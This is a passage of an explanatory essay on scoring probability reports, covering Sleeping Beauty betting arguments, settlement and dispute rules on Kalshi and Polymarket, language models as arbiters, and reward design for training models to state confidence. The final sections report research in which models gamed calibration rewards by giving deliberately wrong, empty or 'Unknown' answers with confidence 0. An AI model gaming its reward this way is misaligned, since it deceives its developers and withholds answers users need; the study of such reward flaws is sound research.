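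Winkler objects that this is the wrong event for Beauty to use. She learns that the experience is happening now, but the calculation uses only the fact that it happens at least once. In a variant that shows the difference, the researchers paint Beauty's room red on one day and blue on the other, choosing the order at random. She cannot see the same colour twice, so c is 0, and her probability for heads falls to exactly 1/3 whether she sees red or blue. It falls even though she knew she would see one or the other, and the colour seems to have nothing to do with the coin.

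According to *Beauty and the Bets*, the colour matters only if she chooses one in advance. Suppose she can stake $3 to win $2 if the coin landed tails, and decides to bet only in a red room. After heads, she has a 1/2 chance of seeing red and losing $3. After tails, she is certain to see red exactly once and win $2. Her average gain is ½ × 2 − ¼ × 3 = $0.25, whereas a single bet in every experiment would lose an average of $0.50. A thirder who has made the same plan, and gives heads 1/3 in the red room, also expects to gain by betting, although the post presents this as an opportunity that thirders miss.

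Yamada's last die example leads to the same formula. A device runs once if the die lands on an odd number and twice if it lands on an even one. Each run offers you a bet on "even" with probability c, and you forget each bet after making it. The probability of an odd number, given that you receive at least one offer, is 1/(3 − c). The fair profit is 50 cents whatever c is, because "even" leads to twice as many bets on average as "odd". On Yamada's analysis, the same fair profit is compatible with any credence in "odd" above 1/3 and up to 1/2.

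### What the theorems establish

The strongest payoff-based argument for 1/3 is a theorem in Conitzer (2015), *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as what day it is.) The theorem covers *additive* decision problems, in which Beauty's choices do not affect how often she wakes or what she knows on waking, and the effect of each choice on the total payoff does not depend on her other choices. Conitzer proved that in these problems a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected total payoff.

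The reason is easy to see in the standard experiment. Suppose an action pays h at the waking after heads, and m and t on Monday and Tuesday after tails. Seen from Sunday, the expected total from taking it at every waking is

½h + ½(m + t)

When she wakes, the thirder values it at

⅓h + ⅓m + ⅓t

The second expression is two thirds of the first, so the same action is best under both. A halfer who follows causal decision theory and divides the tails probability equally between the days values the action at ½h + ¼m + ¼t, and a different action can maximize that value. In Conitzer's example, Left pays 3 at a heads-waking and Right pays 2 at each tails-waking. The halfer chooses Left, since ½ × 3 is more than ½ × 2. But always choosing Right has a higher expected total than always choosing Left, 2 rather than 1.5.

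A halfer who counts both tails-wakings would choose Right. She might justify this choice by evidential decision theory, but that justification does not always work. Conitzer describes a three-sided coin that lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in situation 1 after heads, once in situation 2 after tails, and once in each situation after edge. She can tell the two situations apart. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each waking after edge.

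In situation 1, the halfer gives heads and edge 1/2 each. She takes her choice as evidence that she would choose the same in situation 2, so she values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2 and Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. She reasons the same way in situation 2, so she always chooses Right. Her expected total is 4/3, although always choosing Left would give her 2. Winkler accepts that anyone, whatever her credences, could work out the best plan on Sunday and follow it, but thinks that credences ought to be reliable guides without such a plan.

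Conitzer does not claim that the theorem proves 1/3. Outside additive problems, correct beliefs can lead to bad results. James Shaw had argued for 1/2 with a game in which a thirder following causal decision theory receives $200 but could have had an expected payoff of $250. Conitzer responded with a game that has the same defect but involves no coin toss. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times.

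Beauty assumes that she makes the same choice at both of the other wakings. If she presses Left at both, pressing Right now raises the payoff from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at both, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200. Her credences cannot explain the lower payoff, because nobody disputes that each day has a probability of 1/3.

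Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 0.99, Beauty plays the same game, and with probability 0.01 she instead gets $100 for each press of Left. If her beliefs are correct, she still presses Right and expects $99. If she swaps the two probabilities, she presses Left and gets $201 on average, which is $102 more. A high expected payoff therefore does not show that a belief is correct.

Abramowitz objects to measuring success by expected money at all. If Beauty can bet any fraction of her wealth at even odds, both before going to sleep and at each waking, the highest expected wealth comes from always betting everything on tails. She then ends the experiment with either eight times her money or none. Abramowitz recommends maximising the long-run growth of wealth over repeated experiments, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. Beauty should bet nothing on Sunday. If she stakes a fraction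 b on tails at each waking, the average growth per experiment, measured in logarithms, is

½ ln(1 − b) + ½ · 2 ln(1 + b)

A thirder who considers a single waking maximises

⅓ ln(1 − b) + ⅔ ln(1 + b)

This is again two thirds of the first expression, and both are highest at b = 1/3. Conitzer's theorem explains the agreement, because the logarithms of successive gains and losses add. The 1/3 is the share of her wealth that Beauty bets on tails, and it equals the thirder's probability of heads only by coincidence. With three wakings after tails, she should bet 1/2, while the thirder's probability of heads is 1/4.

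Abramowitz also proved that a thirder who accepts only bets she expects to grow her wealth is safe from Dutch books and that a halfer is not. The halfer in this proof multiplies her gains and losses as if she made the waking bet only once after tails. One bet in the Dutch book against her increases her wealth by 50 percent after heads and reduces it by just under a third at each waking after tails. If she counted the tails loss twice, she would refuse the bet because it shrinks her wealth on average. Abramowitz's own Sunday calculation gives heads 1/2 and counts the tails bet twice, so the theorem does not apply to halfers who reason that way.

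### From the payoff back to the event

We can use a fair coin, without a sleeping volunteer, to test whether a payoff shows which event was meant. Suppose an evaluator gives the score for a report on heads a weight of 1 if the coin lands heads and k if it lands tails. The weighted formula then gives a best report of 1/(1 + k), which is 0.01 if k is 99 and 0.90 if k is 1/9. Any number x strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report when k = (1 − x)/x.

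If the payoff showed which event the question meant, "the coin landed heads" would mean an event with a probability of 0.01 under one payoff and 0.90 under another. Groisman uses a similar calculation to make 1/2 look implausible. If the researchers wake Beauty on every day of the year after tails and only once after heads, the thirder's probability of heads is 1/366. But an evaluator can make 1/366 the best report without waking anyone, by counting the score 365 times after tails and once after heads.

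An event with the right probability exists for every payoff, so the fact that some event fits is no evidence that the asker had it in mind. For example, if the evaluator writes a slip of paper each time he counts a score, and draws one at random after a long series of tosses, the probability that it came from a toss that landed heads is 1/(1 + k). A thirder can fairly say that wakings are different from slips of paper, because Beauty is in one of the wakings and cannot tell which. But that is Elga's symmetry argument, which does not depend on the payoff.

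Even when the candidate events are plainly different, the best report still doesn't show which one was meant. In the singer example, the best report is 0.70 if the scorer counts dancing as performing and weights every outcome equally. It is also 0.70 if the scorer counts only singing, which has a probability of 0.20, but weights the score 28/3 (about nine) times as heavily when she sings.

A full list of the penalties would distinguish these two cases. If she only dances, a higher report reduces the penalty under the first scheme and increases it under the second. The list would show what the scorer counts as Yes, but the asker may have meant something else. Even the full list is not enough for Beauty, because her total Brier penalty after tails, 2r², can be one penalty that counts double or two penalties that each count once. "The coin landed heads" and "this waking is a heads-waking" are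 true for the same coin results, so no payoff that depends only on the coin and her reports can distinguish them.

### Saying what to count

Someone asking a language model such a question can specify what to count, so that halfers and thirders would give the same answer. The answer to "In what share of these experiments does the coin land heads?" is 1/2, and the answer to "What share of all the wakings follow heads?" is 1/3.

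The same ambiguity can occur in ordinary work. Suppose half of a company's customers have a faulty router. These customers each write to the help desk twice, and the rest write once. A model sees one message without the customer's history and has to estimate the probability that the customer's router is faulty. The relevant number for ordering replacements is the share of customers with a fault, which is 1/2. For answering the message, it is the share of messages from those customers, which is 2/3. The request should therefore specify whether it is about a randomly chosen customer or a randomly chosen message.

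Telling the model the costs would not tell it whether to count customers or messages. If missing a fault is five times as costly as an unnecessary repair, a model might multiply the odds by five and report 5/6 for customers or 10/11 for messages. Neither number is the probability of a fault, and both would be useless to a colleague who faced different costs. It is better to ask for the probability alone and apply the costs afterwards.

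## When a question is voided, disputed or decided by a judge

A question writer who has said exactly what to count can still miss a scenario. If that scenario happens, somebody has to settle the question as Yes or No, void it, or pass it to a judge. Forecasters who know the procedure in advance will allow for it, so it affects their reports even if the scenario never happens.

### What each settlement rule asks for

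In the singer example, the difficult outcome is that she only dances, which has probability 0.50. She sings with probability 0.20 and does neither with probability 0.30. The table gives the best report under five rules.

| If she only dances, the question | Best report | Meaning of the report |
|---|---|---|
| settles as No | 0.20 | probability that she sings |
| settles as Yes | 0.70 | probability that she sings or dances |
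| is void | 0.40 | probability that she sings, if we leave out the shows where she only dances |
| goes to a judge, who says Yes with probability 0.30 | 0.35 | probability that the question settles as Yes |
| counts as half a Yes | 0.45 | average result, with half a Yes counted as 0.5 |

A void gives the dancing-only shows a weight of zero in the weighted-score formula, so the best report is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40. This is twice the probability under the strict reading and well below the probability under the loose one. Voids unrelated to the answer would not change the best report.

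With the judge, the question settles as Yes if she sings, or if she only dances and the judge accepts it. The probability of Yes is 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.35. At 100 shows like this one, she would sing at about 20 and only dance at about 50, and the judge would accept about 15 of those 50, so about 35 questions would settle as Yes. A forecaster who always said 0.35 would therefore look well calibrated, although the probability is 0.20 if the question means singing and 0.70 if it means singing or dancing.

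The asker cannot work out the separate probabilities from 0.35 either. If a singer sings with probability 0.30 and dances without singing with probability 0.10, and the judge accepts dancing half the time, the result is also 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.35.

A judge also adds uncertainty that knowing more about the singer can't remove. A forecaster who knew she would only dance would still have to predict the ruling, and the best expected Brier score would be 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

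Some judges may void the question as well as answer it. If she only dances, let j be the probability that the judge says Yes and z the probability that he voids the question. The best report is then

(0.20 + 0.50j) / (1 − 0.50z)

With j at 0.30 and z at 0.40, it is 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44.

### Payment at the last traded price

An exchange has another option, which Kalshi used for Cardi B: it can pay everyone the last traded price. Let v be the fair price of a Yes contract before the show. The contract pays $1 if she sings, nothing if she does neither, and the last traded price if she only dances. If traders expect that last price to equal the present one, then

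v = 0.20 + 0.50v

and v is 0.40, the same as with a void. A trader who buys at 40 cents and gets 40 cents back has gained and lost nothing, so he can ignore the dancing when he decides what to pay.

This stops working once the dancing has started. Traders can see that she has no microphone, and the price moves before the exchange records the last trade. If traders expected dancing to move the price to 26 cents, the price at which Kalshi settled the Cardi B contract, the fair price before the show would be 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.26 = 0.33. Once everyone is sure that she will only dance and that the exchange will pay the last price, the equation becomes v = v. Any price satisfies it, so the price no longer gives any information about the show.

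The rule also gives traders a reason to manipulate the final price. A trader with 10,000 Yes contracts gains $500 by raising that price five cents, which may take only a small trade. An exchange can reduce both problems by using a price from before the unclear event, but then it has to establish when the event began.

### The Khamenei market

In January 2026, Kalshi opened a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" of Iran by certain dates. According to the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), the summary on the trading page stated that the market would resolve to Yes if he "leaves office" before the deadline. Kalshi relied on an exception under which, if he left solely because he had died, it would pay Yes and No holders according to the "last traded price (prior to the death)".

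American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on February 28. Kalshi stopped trading at about 3 p.m. New York time and announced that night that it would apply the exception.

The exception makes a large difference to the fair price. Suppose a trader had given Khamenei a 0.25 chance of dying in office before the deadline and a 0.05 chance of leaving alive, for a total chance of 0.30 that he would be out. Because a death would pay only the earlier price, the fair price was 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. Anyone who read that price as the chance of a new leader would have greatly underestimated that chance.

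Many traders seem to have priced the question as if his death would count as Yes. During the strikes, Kalshi announced on X that the odds of his being out had "surged to 68%". That price is hard to explain if traders knew about the exception, unless they thought he was likely to leave office alive.

Itay Golan held 1,436 Yes contracts with an April 1 deadline, which would have paid $1,436 if settled as Yes. Kalshi paid 29 cents each, or $416.44, according to the *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026). The complaint gives both $575 and $590 as the amount he had spent before fees. Kalshi also told him that the price at 1:14 a.m. was 2 cents, which he considers inconsistent with 29. The two prices may belong to contracts with different deadlines, but Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, who brought the earlier suit, likewise allege that Kalshi never explained which trade counted as the last.

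Leeman's *Betting Company Sued for Refusing to Pay Out $54 Million* quotes Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defending the exception. He said that the rules were clear, that they stopped people from profiting from a death, and that no user lost money because Kalshi had reimbursed all fees and net losses. However, Golan's complaint includes a calculation by Kalshi showing that he lost $182.15 after fees. In an email on the night of the settlement, Kalshi acknowledged that many users had not fully understood the rules.

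Risch and Gliksman sued in a federal court in California on March 5, and Golan sued in New York on March 24. All three seek to represent other traders and argue that Kalshi did not adequately disclose the exception. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early October, so their account of what traders could see remains an allegation. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* described a $54 million lawsuit, and Leeman reported that Kalshi had failed to pay out that sum. In the Risch complaint, $54 million is the total trading volume across all the deadlines. A contract adds to that total each time someone resells it, so the sum in dispute could be much smaller.

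A researcher who uses this market to test a model must choose how to record the result. A report of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.0001 if the researcher records a Yes, 0.49 if he uses the payout of 0.29 as the result, and no score if he voids the question. Only the first choice is appropriate if the model saw the summary without the exception.

### How token holders settle disputes on Polymarket

Kalshi decides its own hard cases. Polymarket leaves most of its disputes to UMA, a separate service that settles them by a vote among holders of its digital tokens. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge it, and the answer stands if nobody does. A first challenge can restart the process with a new proposal, and a later one can lead to a vote. A vote usually takes two to four days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent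 AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). A question can end as Yes, No or 50–50, which is the "half a Yes" in the table above.

Voters with more tokens have more votes, and UMA fines those who vote with the minority. UMA says the fine pushes voters towards the correct answer, which it does if each voter expects the others to vote correctly. But a voter who thinks dancing counts as performing, and expects most tokens to back No, has a financial reason to vote No too. A forecaster who wants to predict the ruling must therefore consider how voters expect each other to vote.

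Disputes are rare on Polymarket. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes in blockchain records covering 185,550 questions and 159,447 proposed answers, so about 1 percent of proposed answers led to a dispute. A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2 percent of contracts go to a UMA vote. That figure is lower at least partly because a first challenge does not always lead to a vote.

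The Journal's own analysis, published in May 2026, linked at least 60 percent of the UMA voters active over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five of all disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. If that share also holds for the 0.2 percent of contracts that go to a vote, about one in 2,500 of all contracts has a voter with a known stake.

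The low overall rate is a poor guide to the risk of a dispute over a vague question, because most contracts end in an outcome that nobody would argue about. In the singer example, half of the possible outcomes are open to dispute. The number of disputes is also rising, with more than 1,150 in the first months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

A ruling can be correct even if some voters had a stake in it. One voter, who admitted betting on disputes he was helping to decide, told The Wall Street Journal that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on their research. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation. But the ten largest holders cast more than half the votes in most disputes, so a few voters with a stake could strongly influence a ruling.

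Garrick Wilhelm, a new trader, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87 percent of the voting tokens were cast for the view that this truce covered Hezbollah. Wilhelm may have judged Hezbollah's intentions correctly and still lost, because the bet depended on whether a truce with Lebanon counted.

### Language models as arbiters

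A language model has no bets of its own and can settle a question cheaply, so researchers have begun testing models as arbiters. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected 140,582 Polymarket events and found that 558 had been disputed. They tested five models with web search on the 259 disputed events that had reached a final answer. Each model judged every case three times, and its majority answer counted as its ruling.

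| Model | Agreement with the final ruling | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three are too close to rank, because a sample of 259 leaves a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points on each figure. Even the high scores may be misleading. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before the UMA decision, but only the prompt enforced this, so a model could have copied the ruling from a news report. A simple policy, such as always upholding the first proposed answer, might also do much better than chance.

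Kota tested how well AI models settle ordinary questions, rather than disputed ones, using 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed after May 1, 2025. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) received the same search results for each question. A vote weighted by their stated confidence matched Kalshi's answer 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for the best single model and 59 percent for always answering No. Voting added little because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

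Letting the models debate reduced agreement to about 76 percent, because confident models with the wrong answer persuaded others that had started with the right one.

Kota proposes settling a question automatically only when all three models agree with high confidence. They did so on 47 percent of the questions, and their answer matched Kalshi's on 97.9 percent of those. On the rest, which Kota would send to people, the weighted vote would have matched Kalshi only about 71 percent of the time. Confident agreement among the models therefore identifies the easy questions fairly well, but more than half the questions would still need a person.

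Both studies measured agreement with an official ruling, which differs from accuracy about the event whenever the ruling and the asker's reading differ. Suppose the singer only dances at half of her shows, a model arbiter applies the strict reading of the question without error, and the official judge accepts dancing 30 percent of the time. The model and the judge agree whenever she sings or does neither, and at 70 percent of the shows where she only dances, so their total agreement is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.85. A model that copied the judge perfectly would score 1.00 for agreement but would be right about whether she sang at only 85 percent of the shows.

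The problem is most serious for disputes, which are often about how to read the question. Wen and colleagues describe a market with more than $200 million in trading on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA's voters ruled No. A model that also answers No has matched the voters, but people who call the outfit a suit would say both were wrong. An independent check, like the expert's review of FutureSearch's automatic resolver, comes closer to measuring accuracy, although the expert also has to choose a reading.

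Wen and colleagues also tested whether four models could predict disputes from the text of the rules. The test used 549 disputed questions and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The models' accuracy ranged from 40 to 57 percent. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world and that the clarity of the wording is not decisive.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. A gap in the wording causes a dispute only when something happens that the wording doesn't cover, so a vague question can easily settle without one. GPT-4o's 40 percent is also too far below half to be chance. It predicted a dispute for about 46 percent of the undisputed questions and 26 percent of the disputed ones, so the text seems to have contained some information that the model interpreted the wrong way round. One possible reason is that question writers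 write clearer rules for topics on which they expect arguments.

### What each remedy costs

Voiding a question is easy and avoids a ruling, but it wastes the question. A test with 200 questions like the singer's would lose about 100 of them. If the asker also requests the probability of a void, he can work out the probability under each reading. For example, a reported probability of 0.40 and a void probability of 0.50 give 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 for the strict reading and 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 for the loose one.

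Naming a judge ensures that every question gets an answer, but the forecaster then has to predict the judge's ruling as well as the event. This added difficulty shrinks as the judge becomes more predictable. If past decisions show that the judge accepts dancing only 5 percent of the time, the best report is 0.225, close to the 0.20 for the strict reading. The asker should therefore choose a judge who has no stake in the answer and publishes reasons that forecasters can study.

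Clarifying the question works best before anyone has answered it. Suppose forecasters think a clarifying note will specify the loose reading with probability 0.30 and the strict one with probability 0.70, regardless of what she does. Before the note, the best report is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.35, the same as with the judge. Afterwards, it is 0.70 if the note specifies the loose reading and 0.20 if it specifies the strict one. If the evaluator scores the old reports under the new wording, he penalises forecasters for failing to predict the note. He should collect new reports instead, which is easy with a language model but may be impossible if the show has already taken place.

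Polymarket often uses clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them and matched clarifications to requests for an answer in 1,711 cases (one clarification can apply to several requests). In 83 percent of these cases, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. It could still have come after the event, since the blockchain does not record when the news broke.

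The asker can also separate the event from the ruling by asking two questions: whether she will sing, and whether the judge will say Yes if she only dances. If a forecaster answers 0.20 and 0.30, and adds that she will only dance with probability 0.50, the fan gets the probability that she sings, 0.20, and the trader gets the probability of a Yes ruling, 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.35. The second question is void unless she only dances, which does no harm because the asker wants the probability for exactly those shows.

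This takes more work, and the second question produces few scores if the difficult outcome is rare. Someone must still establish whether Cardi B sang, which Kalshi could not tell from the broadcast of her appearance.

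## Training a model to state its confidence

In the examples so far, somebody else fixed the question and the forecaster chose only a number. Developers also train language models to answer a question and then state how likely the answer is to be right. The stated confidence is then the probability that the grader, usually a program that compares the answer with a reference, will mark the answer correct. The model's answer therefore determines which event the probability refers to.

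Developers usually train models to state their confidence through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a formula gives each answer a reward, and training makes text that received a high reward more likely. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training with this kind of reward raised the average confidence of one model, Qwen3-8B, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident on competition mathematics problems.

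### When a wrong answer earns more

An obvious remedy is to reward the model with minus the Brier score of its confidence. Suppose its best answer to some question has a 0.4 chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.4, its average reward is

−(0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = −0.24

If it instead writes "banana" with a confidence of 0, the answer is certainly wrong, the confidence is exactly right, and the reward is 0, the maximum under this rule. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is therefore the best policy on every question unless the model is certain of its answer.

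This is consistent with the proof that the Brier score is proper, because the proof applies to different reports on the same event, and answering "banana" changes the event. Human forecasters can similarly improve their average scores by answering only easy questions, but a model that writes its own answers can make any question easy.

Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer solves the problem. The honest answer now gets an average reward of 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16, while "banana" still gets 0. In general, an answer with a chance p of being right gets an average of p − p(1 − p) = p², so the answer most likely to be right also gets the highest average reward. If minus the log score replaces the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, and "banana" again gets the higher reward.

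| Reward | Honest answer, 0.4 chance of being right | Wrong answer, confidence 0 | Wrong answer earns more if the best answer's chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| minus Brier | −0.24 | 0 | below 1 |
| 1 if correct, minus Brier | 0.16 | 0 | never |
| 1 if correct, minus twice Brier | −0.08 | 0 | below 0.50 |
| minus log | −0.67 | 0 | below 1 |
| 1 if correct, minus log | −0.27 | 0 | below about 0.65 |

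### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 when the grader accepts the answer and 0 when it does not, and r is the stated confidence, the reward is the one in the second row of the table:

y − (r − y)²

They prove that the best confidence to state for any answer is the probability that the grader will accept it. They also prove that, when confidence is stated honestly, the answer most likely to be accepted earns the most reward.

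They also work out which other scoring rules would do. Let S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) be the penalties after a correct and an incorrect answer, and let λ be the bonus for a correct one. An answer with a chance p of being right, honestly reported, earns on average

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

When p rises slightly, the honest report rises with it, but the change in the report has no effect on the expected penalty to first order, because an honest report is already at the minimum. The slope of W is therefore λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. A likelier answer never earns less than an unlikelier one if

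S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough for every p.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence level.

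The measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and averages over six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
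|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions, so the 0.9-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference in calibration is far too large for chance to explain. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and its accuracy was 72.7 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for correctness-only training. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidences to several answers that could not all be right.

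Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis. A separate 7-billion-parameter model was trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. It did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but this approach requires running two large models.

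Damani and colleagues also tested rewards that should fail. They rewarded a model already trained for accuracy with only minus the Brier score, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. They tested the log score with a correctness bonus on a toy problem in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. The model learned to answer −1, which was not one of the options, with confidence 0. With the Brier score instead, accuracy on the same problem was 34.4 percent.

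On HotpotQA, however, the log version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5 percent and its calibration error was 0.07. One possible reason is that the toy prompt told the model it could answer −1 with confidence 0, while the HotpotQA prompt didn't suggest giving up. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes that this sort of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces, so it can't reinforce a high-scoring trick that never appears in the samples. The test may also have missed some cases of giving up, because it excluded the questions with missing paragraphs, where a wrong answer with confidence 0 is most advantageous.

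### Scoring an answer already given

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score with no bonus for correctness. The method avoided the disastrous result that the table above suggests by generating the answer first and then treating it as part of the question, so training changed only how the model produced its confidence. Because the event was fixed before the model gave its number, the ordinary proof of propriety applied, and training could not teach the model to answer "banana".

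Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They limited how close the scored confidence could come to 0 or 1, to avoid infinite penalties. The calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. The confidences also became more informative, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

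The calibration error on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training, but on common-sense questions it stayed at about 0.29. Three other models trained the same way, two from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, ended with errors between 0.09 and 0.15 on TriviaQA. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every model.

Damani and colleagues tested more directly whether fixing the answer matters. They repeated their Brier-only training from the same starting model, but applied the reward only to the analysis and confidence, not to the reasoning and answer. Accuracy was 62.0 percent instead of zero, and the calibration error was 0.08, somewhat worse than RLCR's 0.03.

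A developer who holds the answer fixed can therefore use any proper scoring rule, but this stage of training does not train the model to find better answers, so the approach suits a model that already answers well. A developer who wants to improve answers and confidence together needs to add a bonus for correctness and must check that the bonus is large enough.

### Which rewards a model can exploit

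Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a simple way to check. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for an incorrect one. Their theorem says that a reward weakly encourages both honesty and good answers exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1

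and f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. The condition on the slopes makes honest reporting optimal. The other condition means that a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even when the model has almost no confidence in it. It is enough to check the lowest confidence because, as c rises, f never falls and g never rises.

With RLCR, the rewards for correct and wrong answers both approach 0 as confidence approaches 0, so RLCR only just meets the requirement that a correct answer never earn less than a wrong one. Doubling the Brier penalty violates this requirement, because at confidence near 0 a correct answer earns about 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns about 0. The log score fails it too, because the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 0.

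An unlimited penalty is acceptable if it falls on confident wrong answers. Tan and colleagues propose a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for an incorrect one. The reward for an incorrect answer falls without limit as c approaches 1, but both rewards are 0 at c = 0, so the proposal passes. The answer with a 0.4 chance of being correct earns about 0.09 on average when c = 0.4, which is more than "banana" earns.

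They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with these and other rewards on two collections of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. Rewarding only the Brier or log score reduced accuracy to 0.03 percent or less on every dataset. The table shows accuracy on the HotpotQA version in which they removed two paragraphs at random from each question. The hardest questions lost both relevant paragraphs.

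| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 if correct, minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 if correct, minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 if correct, minus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This is the expected result of the 0.50 threshold, since more of the hard questions fall below it. The log score has a higher threshold, and the model lost more correct answers with it. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. A user might welcome this on a hopeless question, but the model also gave up on questions it had a fair chance of answering correctly.

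Training does not always lead a model to the behavior that would, in theory, earn the most reward. On one of the mathematics collections, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On the other, the double Brier penalty had hardly any effect, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work. They also warn that it is easy to miss when a model gives up selectively, because overall accuracy can still rise during training.

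Passing the test doesn't guarantee good results either. Most of the rewards that passed gave about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone. But on the easy problems in the harder mathematics collection, training with the reward that uses c + ln(1 − c) gave only 33 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for rewarding correctness alone.

A developer who must use the log score can limit the confidence range. If the lowest allowed confidence is 1/203, the difference between the two log penalties is at most ln 202 (about 5.3), so a bonus of that size is enough. Tan and colleagues tested an equivalent reward, with a bonus of 1 and the log score divided by 5.3, and found no sign of deliberately wrong answers.

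The choice among sound rewards still affects calibration, because training does not reach the optimum exactly. Some rewards penalise overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models generally erred in the direction that the reward penalised less.

### Several answers with a confidence each

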